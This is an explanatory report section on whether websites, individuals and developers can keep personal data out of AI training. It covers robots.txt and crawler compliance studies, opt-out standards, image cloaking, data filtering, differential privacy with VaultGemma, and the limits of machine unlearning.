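Some people have tried to manage their data together without waiting for court rulings. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store copies of their health data and choose which research projects, such as a study of pollen allergies, may use it. Members govern the cooperative, which gives them a collective say that people don't get from a form for objecting to Meta's AI training.

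The arrangement works because researchers need the cooperative's permission to get the data. Scrapers don't need that permission to copy what is on the open web. Ruth could put her medical records in a cooperative and vote on who studies them, but anyone could still copy her rowing club's online newsletter.

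## Can websites and individuals keep personal data out of training sets?

The rowing club could ask OpenAI not to train on its newsletter by putting two lines in a text file on its website:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Website owners have used this file, robots.txt, since 1994 to tell crawlers where they may go. GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, and the slash stands for every page on the site. A crawler that follows the convention downloads robots.txt first and looks for rules under its own name. If it finds none, it follows any rules addressed to all crawlers, and if there is no file, it treats the whole site as open. A longer path overrides a shorter one, so the club could add "Allow: /results/" to keep its race results available.

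The club would need more entries for Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and other crawlers. OpenAI also has one crawler for search and another that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it, and a rule for GPTBot doesn't affect either.

Obeying robots.txt is voluntary because a web server doesn't consult the file before it sends a page. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the internet standard's warning that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler can technically ignore a site's refusal, whatever legal weight that refusal has in Europe.

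### How many sites refuse

Restrictions on crawling spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that supply popular training sets. Within a year, robots.txt rules had fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a cleaned-up extract of Common Crawl, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

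More recent counts vary with the kind of site. In September 2026, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reported that 12.7% of 11,100 popular sites had a rule blocking an AI crawler by name. Among newspapers, the figure was 64%. The headline figure also includes another 27.2% of sites that, by Zyte's count, block all crawlers. This group is a doubtful measure of opposition to AI, since the rule may be years old, and a site that really blocked every crawler would also disappear from search engines. Mehri and colleagues found no site that blocked every crawler among 569 business software and finance startups, and only 3.2% blocked a training crawler. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of Cloudflare customers' sites block AI training.

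The pattern mostly reflects commercial interests, since newspapers sell their text, while startups want people and chatbots to find them. None of these surveys separately covers clubs, health forums or old job sites, where private individuals are more likely to appear.

### Which crawlers obey

The best controlled test ran on a busy Duke University website in early 2025. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) replaced the site's robots.txt file every two weeks with a stricter version. The third version allowed most crawlers into only one folder, and the last barred them from the whole site. Eight crawlers, including Google's and Microsoft's, were exempt. The researchers scored each crawler by the share of its requests that the rules allowed. Under the full ban, the only permitted request was for robots.txt itself.

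| Crawler | Operator | Had the operator promised to obey? | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed a complete ban. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, scored poorly under the partial ban, possibly because it was using an older copy of the rules, but Kim and colleagues did not investigate that. Applebot's low scores may be misleading, because Apple's policy is to follow Googlebot's rules when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the study's file exempted Googlebot.

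The test covers one site and is nearly two years old. It also identifies crawlers by the names they give, so a scraper posing as an ordinary visitor's browser does not appear in the table. A different scraper falsely using GPTBot's name would lower GPTBot's score. Automated browsers, a common scraping tool, scored 1% under the full ban. The study is good evidence that some large developers' named crawlers obey a clear refusal, but it cannot show how much copying a refusal prevents.

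### A shared opt-out that is not yet working

Keeping a list of every developer's crawlers is tedious, and new ones keep appearing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common way to express preferences about AI. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the uses a site could permit or refuse. A companion draft, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), would add a "Content-Usage" line to robots.txt, but it had expired by July 2026. The IETF working group, which is not working on enforcement, failed to reach consensus in an earlier final review and has since dropped some of the more disputed terms.

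On 30 October 2026, an Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, submitted a simpler proposal. A site would write an ordinary robots.txt rule, but put "__usage_ai-training" where the crawler's name usually goes. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will honour the rule from 1 February 2027, Google plans to do so early that year, OpenAI expects to take some months, and Anthropic has begun the work but given no date. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, complains that much of the coverage left out how the announcements relate to the IETF's unfinished work. The IETF has not endorsed Kelley's draft, which expires in May 2027 unless he renews it.

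The proposal would save website owners work, but it restricts training rather than collection. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* quotes the draft's statement that the signal "is not a directive for crawling behavior", so a company could still copy Ruth's page for its search index. Training also remains allowed by default. Meta has praised the idea without committing to it. Google would leave the pages of sites that refuse training this way out of Gemini answers that draw on the web, which gives owners a reason not to use the signal.

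### Blocking, charging and login walls

A website can also refuse to send the page. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for more than a fifth of the web, can stop a crawler before it reaches a customer's site. In July 2025, it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new customers' domains. A year later, Cloudflare announced in *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) that from September, the default for new domains would be to block training crawlers only on pages with advertisements. This default suits commercial publishers, but a club newsletter or personal blog often has no advertisements, so its owner would have to change the setting to block these crawlers.

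Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, so a site that blocks it can lose its place in search results. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has offered a compromise that blocks crawlers used only for training, lets those three in for search, and adds a request not to train to robots.txt. As Rijo points out, the three companies still receive the page, and the site depends on them to honour the request. Microsoft does not expect to support the request until early 2027.

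In July 2025, Cloudflare also launched a private test of "pay per crawl", which lets a site demand payment before it releases a page. The company was still adding pricing options in June 2026, but in July it announced a plan to pay publishers when their work shapes an AI answer, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026). Neither scheme pays the people described on the page, and their data still enters the training set if a developer accepts the price.

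Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare argue in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that blocking has helped to create a market, and they count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Their count starts two years before the default block, so it can't show that blocking produced the deals.

Login walls are a stronger barrier because a crawler without an account cannot read the page, even if it ignores robots.txt. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X now show logged-out visitors only part of what their members post. But scrapers can create accounts. In January 2025, LinkedIn sued the company behind Proxycurl, a scraping service, alleging that it had used hundreds of thousands of fake accounts to copy profiles. The service closed that July. A login wall also does not stop the platform from training on its members' posts or licensing them to others.

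### Cloaked photographs

Some tools try to make pictures useless for AI training. Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes small changes to the pixels of a face. A recognition system trained on the altered pictures should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph. The developers reported at least 95% protection in their tests. By January 2021, they had found that Microsoft's face recognition service could withstand these changes, and they released a new version that April.

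Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explained in 2021 that updates cannot fix the underlying problem, because a person has to choose the alteration before posting the picture, while a scraper can keep the picture until someone builds a system that can recognize the person despite the alteration. Fawkes also worked less well in its developers' tests when the system had some unaltered pictures of the same person. Almost everyone has some unaltered pictures online, often because friends posted them.

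Glaze and Nightshade, from the same university, use similar methods to protect artists' work from image generators. In 2025, another team presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them. Cloaking may still hinder careless scrapers, but it is a poor way to protect privacy in the long term.

### What one person can do

The easiest step is to change a setting on a platform. LinkedIn, for example, lets members opt out of having their data used to train its generative AI, but opting out does not undo earlier training. The setting also applies only to LinkedIn and its affiliates, so an outside scraper can still collect whatever is public.

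Europeans can also use OpenAI's and Meta's objection forms, but neither company appears to have published how many people objected or how many requests it granted.

Opt-out registries let people list material that cooperating developers should skip. Spawning, the company behind the removal tool linked from CommonPool, announced in March 2023 that its registry held about 80 million images whose owners did not want them used for the next version of Stable Diffusion. Most came from platforms that registered their collections in bulk, so a registry can work on a large scale when an organisation with a catalogue uses it. Someone who appears in other people's photos, such as a wedding guest, has no catalogue to register and would have to find each picture separately.

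Someone can also ask a dataset's host to delete an entry. A patient who found medical photographs in LAION-5B did this and was referred back to the original website. That website may be the better place to start, because removing a picture there breaks the dataset's link to it, although the caption and any earlier downloads remain. A text collection such as the Pile contains the words themselves, so taking down the original page does not remove them from the dataset.

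No published study seems to have measured how often deletion requests to AI datasets succeed. The closest evidence concerns people-search sites, which sell addresses and similar details. In 2024, Consumer Reports tested removals from 13 of them. Manual requests removed about 70% of the listings, and paid removal services together removed about a third within four months. Those sites organise their records by name and mostly provide an opt-out form, so requests probably succeed less often with a dataset that does neither.

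### Why refusals miss so much

Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, Ruth could not set the rules, because the job site, the rowing club, the photo host and the health forum each control their own file and none has to ask her. The club can disallow crawling of its newsletter folder, but robots.txt works by address, so no rule can cover every page that mentions Ruth. She would have to find those pages and then persuade four operators, who may want different things, to block them.

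She may also be too late, because most of the crawls behind CommonPool predate the rules against AI crawlers. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but a rule added in 2024 doesn't remove a page from its 2019 archive. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's download script ignored sites' current robots.txt rules but respected "do not use" tags attached to individual images. The script could therefore still download untagged images from a site that had blocked crawlers.

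Refusing scraping is also less effective once copies of the data exist elsewhere. In August 2025, Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages, after finding that AI companies had taken Reddit posts from the archive. Unlike Reddit, someone whose résumé has spread to several document-sharing sites usually has neither the staff to notice scraping nor the power to act against it.

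Sites that refuse training usually still allow the search tools that an AI agent can use to look people up. Only 0.5% of the startups in Mehri and colleagues' sample blocked an AI search crawler, and according to Rijo, under 1% of Cloudflare sites block search.

### What closing the web costs

Researchers, archives and small developers often depend on open crawls, so a rule aimed at AI companies can shut them out too. Zyte found that 7.3% of popular sites name Common Crawl's CCBot in a rule restricting access, nearly as many as name GPTBot (8.4%). Longpre and colleagues warn that such restrictions harm academic and non-commercial work as well as commercial AI. Large developers can buy licences instead. Google has a further advantage because few sites will risk their search traffic by blocking its crawler. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google has access to about twice as much information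 as other leading AI companies.

Blocking crawlers may also lower the quality of the data that remains open. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that reputable news sites restricted AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites did. A developer that obeys these restrictions and cannot afford licences may end up with worse sources.

Closing a whole site to crawlers often does little for privacy and makes research harder. If a newspaper blocks CCBot and then sells its archive to a developer, historians lose a source while the people in the articles still end up in a training set. A licence can help those people a little if it requires the developer to delete posts that users later remove, as Reddit says its licences do. There is a much stronger case for closing pages such as old résumés and members' contact lists, which expose people and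 have little research value. A job site could put old résumés behind a login and leave its vacancies open, and a rowing club could do the same with its rota while keeping race results public.

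## Can developers take personal data out of datasets and models?

The rowing club can do little once a crawler has copied its newsletter, but developers have several options. They can skip some sites when scraping, delete personal details before training, train in a way that limits what the model retains, try to remove personal data from a finished model, or block it in the model's answers. The EDPB recommends most of these measures in its draft scraping guidelines but reports no tests of how well they work. Researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

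### Skipping sites and filtering text

The simplest measure is to give the crawler a list of sites or kinds of site to avoid. This is the most complete protection, because nothing on an excluded page can leak from the model. It suits sites that exist to publish personal details, such as address directories. It works much less well for details scattered across ordinary sites. Many of the résumés in CommonPool came from general image servers, for example, and a developer that excluded those servers would also lose many harmless pictures. Excluding health forums would keep out Ruth Hallam's question about Crohn's disease, but also the answers that might make a model useful to other patients.

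On the pages that remain, a developer can run a pattern filter, which deletes any string formatted like, say, a telephone number. Such filters need little enough computing power to run on billions of pages, but they make many mistakes. Subramani and colleagues' figures for the Pile suggest that a filter for North American telephone numbers would delete between three and four other strings for every real number. It would also miss numbers written out in words, and no pattern can catch names.

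A model-based filter uses the surrounding text to assess whether a passage is about a real person. It can catch a diagnosis or a criminal record, but it is slower and also makes mistakes. In Minamoto and colleagues' Japanese study, deleting every text that one small model flagged would have removed about eight harmless texts for each sensitive one, but requiring two models to agree missed most of the sensitive texts.

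Face detectors also miss people, as Hong and colleagues found with CommonPool's face blurring. Even a filter that caught every name would leave many other details that could identify people, as Wen and Li's tests on masked interviews showed.

### When deleting one address exposes another

Removing some people's details can also make a model reveal other people's. The researchers behind *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* inserted email addresses into Wikipedia passages, each address only once, and gave GPT-2 XL extra training on the result. They then repeated three steps:

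1. They gave the model 25,000 fixed prompts and noted which of the addresses it output.
2. They deleted those addresses from the training data.
3. They trained the original model again on what was left.

The retrained model no longer output the deleted addresses, but it output others that had not appeared before. New addresses kept appearing until the fourth round of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the researchers retrained the model five times without deleting anything, and these models revealed fewer new addresses than the models retrained after a deletion.

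The first model had probably been close to outputting the newly exposed addresses already, since they were nearly as predictable to it as the ones it did output. The researchers always took the model's most likely continuation, so the second most likely address could appear only once the most likely one was gone.

Thorough filtering should still lower the risk, on average, for the people whose data remains. In the experiment, adding more addresses made the ones already in the data easier to extract, in one case by a factor of more than seven. But small removals, such as a batch of opt-out requests, can shift the risk onto someone who made no request. A developer that tests only whether the deleted details are gone would not notice this. The experiment used extra training on a small, old model, so its rates may not apply to a large model trained from scratch.

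### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes all but one of the copies and near-copies of a text, because repetition makes memorisation more likely. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested several models on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. Given the first half of a passage, two ordinary small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, reproduced the second half exactly about 11% of the time. They note that earlier research found that models almost never memorise passages that occur once. This suggests that removing copies deals with the main cause of memorisation, though it isn't a direct test of deduplication.

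Personal details often repeat across documents that are otherwise different. If every issue of the newsletter ends with Ruth's telephone number, software that compares whole pages will keep them all. Partial overlaps, such as similar names, can also expose personal data. In the *Ripple Effects* experiments, no address occurred twice, yet 177 became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When the researchers removed later text containing similar names and repeated that stretch of training, the model no longer output 167 of them. A developer can delete duplicate pages, but it can hardly delete all text containing similar names to protect one person's address.

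Developers also repeat good material on purpose. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's technical report on its language model of that name, the training mixture gave more weight to better sources, so a single document could appear up to seven times.

### Replacing real records with artificial ones

A company could train an assistant on synthetic data, such as invented patient letters, so that no real patient's letter enters the training data.

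The invented letters come from a model trained on real ones. If that model memorised a patient's address, it can copy the address into the synthetic set. To prevent this, the developer can train the model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits one record's influence. *DP-RFT* (2026) proposes one way to do so. The guarantee then also covers the synthetic letters, because no later computation on a differentially private result can weaken it unless that computation uses the original data again, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

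The synthetic text may be less accurate, though. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, further trained the model GPT-J on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles from their titles. For articles on AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at a loose setting and 31.6% at a stricter one. The original GPT-J, without this extra training, scored 32.9%, so training at the stricter setting did not improve accuracy. An automated checker produced these scores, but human readers who rated a sample also found more unsupported claims in the articles from the model trained with differential privacy.

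### What differential privacy promises

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, any outcome of training must be almost as likely without the record as with it. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

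If ε = 2 and δ is small enough to ignore, someone who studies the model to learn whether its developer used a particular record can multiply their odds by at most e², or about 7.4. An even guess can rise from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, a probability of 88%, and a 1% guess can rise to about 7%. These limits hold for any attack, even if the attacker knows every other record. No filter offers a comparable guarantee. But 88% is still a fairly confident guess, and the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 16, the looser setting in the GPT-J test, the odds could in principle rise by a factor of nearly nine million.

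Developers usually achieve this with a modified training procedure called DP-SGD. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, set out its steps, which the developer repeats many times:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. For each example separately, compute the change to the model's parameters that would improve its predictions of that example.
3. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
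4. Average the changes, add random noise in proportion to that size, and update the model.

To memorise an unusual telephone number, a model has to change a lot in response to a single example. Private training limits the size of that change and adds noise that hides what is left. Thousands of examples push the model towards the same rules of grammar, so their combined effect is much larger than the noise. Private training needs enormous batches because it relies on this combined effect.

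### A language model trained this way

Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. At the time, it was the largest model with downloadable parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google trained it on 2,048 chips, in batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Its privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε ≤ 2 and δ of about one in nine billion.

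Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on roughly a million training samples, and VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation in this test.

Quality fell considerably. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2 XL, from 2019. The first three rows come from Google's report and the last two from Ramesh and colleagues.

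| Share correct | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the best continuation of a text | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Claims in generated articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Claims in generated articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma and has about twice as many parameters, also did clearly better on both kinds of article. VaultGemma is too small to show how much quality a leading commercial model would lose with private training.

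Some of this loss is intended, because private training is meant to hide facts that appear only once. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model did not learn even those. The thresholds would be different for a model trained on trillions of words, since larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. The main concern is that private models more often stated something false rather than simply leaving out the missing facts. The experiment tested encyclopedia topics, not people. If the same happens with people, a private model would be less likely to repeat Ruth's real address and more likely to invent something about her, as ChatGPT did about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

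### A sequence is not a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of roughly 750 words, but a person can appear in many sequences. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the company's announcement of the model, that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

Under the formula, the protection weakens quickly as data is repeated. If Ruth's number appears in five sequences, the limits multiply, and the odds that her data was used can rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An even guess could then become 99.995% certain, although this is the most the guarantee permits and a real attack might achieve far less. Google's report confirms that its guarantee counts each copy of a repeated document separately.

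Diwan and colleagues tested this gap with passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with about 11% for the two ordinary models, so private training reduced verbatim memorisation of this widely copied text by only about 30%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. These results are consistent with Google's finding of no memorisation in a random sample, because such a sample consists mostly of passages that occur once.

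Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. In two of 200 replies, they could match the details to a real person. They acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation, since they could not see the training data. A model that combines a common name with a large employer will sometimes describe a real person by chance.

The natural remedy is to protect everything about a person at once, and Ganesh and colleagues explain how this could work for email. Protecting each message separately does little for facts that recur across someone's messages, such as their religion. Protecting everything a person sent still leaves out what others wrote to them, such as a friend's good wishes after an operation. Ganesh and colleagues therefore assign each message to its sender and all its recipients, and limit how many messages involving any one person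 the model may train on. A company could then promise that the model would be nearly the same if the text of every email someone sent or received had been different.

That requires a list of the people involved in each message, which emails have but scraped web pages lack. To give Ruth this protection, a developer would have to work out that the newsletter, the greenhouse photograph and the forum question all concern her, and she would want to prevent exactly that linking. Ganesh and colleagues recognise a similar problem with photographs, where somebody would first have to identify the faces. Protecting sequences is therefore a practical compromise for scraped data, and it works best for people who appear online only once or twice.

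### Unlearning, and how to tell whether it worked

If someone asks for deletion after training, the reliable response is to remove their data and train the model again, which takes weeks or months of computing for a large model. Machine unlearning covers methods that adjust the finished model instead and need less computing. Ordinary training makes a model more likely to produce the passages it is trained on. A common unlearning method reverses this process for the passage to be forgotten, while additional training is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

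A model that no longer outputs Ruth's number may still contain it. Unlearning may have only taught the model to avoid one kind of answer, so a different question could bring the number back. Proper verification compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on her data, but that requires retraining, the expense unlearning was supposed to avoid. Researchers can do this with small models, but a company answering a deletion request usually can't.

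*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which proposes common tests for models that handle both text and images, shows why a relearning test needs a comparison model. In this test, the auditor trains the unlearned model on some of the deleted material and checks whether the rest comes back. Recovery alone proves little, because any model can learn new facts. The auditor also has to give the same training to a model that never saw the deleted material. If the unlearned model recovers consistently faster, it has probably retained some of the deleted information.

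Compressing a model can bring back unlearned data without any further training. Companies often compress a model before using it, by storing each parameter less precisely. Suppose the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so compression cancels the change. Many unlearning methods make small changes like this to avoid damaging the model.

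Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Compression to eight bits per parameter did no harm, but compression to four bits restored forgotten content, even in models that had passed a compliance check. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, compression can restore 80% or more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. As a remedy, it proposes making unlearning's changes to the parameters large enough to survive the rounding done in compression.

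The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) does better. After four-bit compression, the model's score for verbatim memorisation of deleted book passages stayed below 1 on a 100-point scale. But on news articles, that score rose from about 1.1 to 5.8, and its score for knowledge of the articles' contents rose by 9.4 points. The model copied little of the articles' text, but it was not equivalent to a model that had never seen them.

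An attacker can also change how the program picks words from the model's predictions. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this recovered much more private information than compression did. With one unlearning method, the attack recovered more the longer the unlearning had run, so a developer who checks only ordinary answers could think the model had become safer when its private information had become easier to recover. The attack recovered nothing in at least one other setting.

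Even perfect unlearning could expose other people's details, as retraining did in the email experiments. For now, unlearning can make an ordinary user less likely to see someone's data, but it is weak evidence that a developer has erased the data, particularly if anyone can download and probe the model.

### Blocking the answer

An output filter checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. It may look for patterns such as card numbers, compare the reply with a list of blocked strings, or use another model to flag replies that reveal something sensitive. The filter takes effect immediately, without retraining, and can also block a false statement like the one about Holmen.

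To block Ruth's number with a filter, the developer has to keep a record of it. Blocking her name instead would also affect every other Ruth Hallam. Filters that look for exact matches are also easy to get around. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues argued in 2023 that preventing word-for-word copying gives "a false sense of privacy", because a model can reveal the same content in slightly different words. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can run it without the filter.

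### People who contributed nothing

All these measures deal with individual records, such as a page, a face or a telephone number. They do much less to limit what a model can infer about a person from other people's records, and differential privacy allows such inferences by design.

Suppose 100,000 customers with a certain buying pattern agree to tell a shop whether they are pregnant, and 80,000 of them are. The shop publishes the count with differential privacy at ε = 2. One person can change the count by at most 1, so noise that typically shifts it by less than 1 is enough, and the published share is still almost exactly 80%. If the shop sees the same pattern in the purchases of a customer who never took part, it can conclude that she is probably pregnant. Differential privacy strongly protects every participant but does not protect her from this inference. A much smaller ε would barely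 help her. At ε = 0.01, the count would typically be off by about 100, which changes the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point.

The reasoning in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* about the smoker Mr S implies that the method is working properly when it allows such predictions. Mühlhoff objects in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* that companies can now apply these predictions to anybody and present this as good privacy practice.

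The method does block some inferences about people outside the dataset. Because it limits the influence of each record, it limits what a model can learn about them from a single relative or friend. If one identical twin's genome is a single record in a training set protected this way, the other twin gains some protection too. In the example of the gang tattoo, a recognition system trained with a strong guarantee for each contributor could learn little from Adam's pictures alone. But if several hundred people had posted the same tattoo, the system could learn to recognise Ben's. Deleting Adam's pictures, or unlearning them perfectly, would then make almost no difference to Ben.
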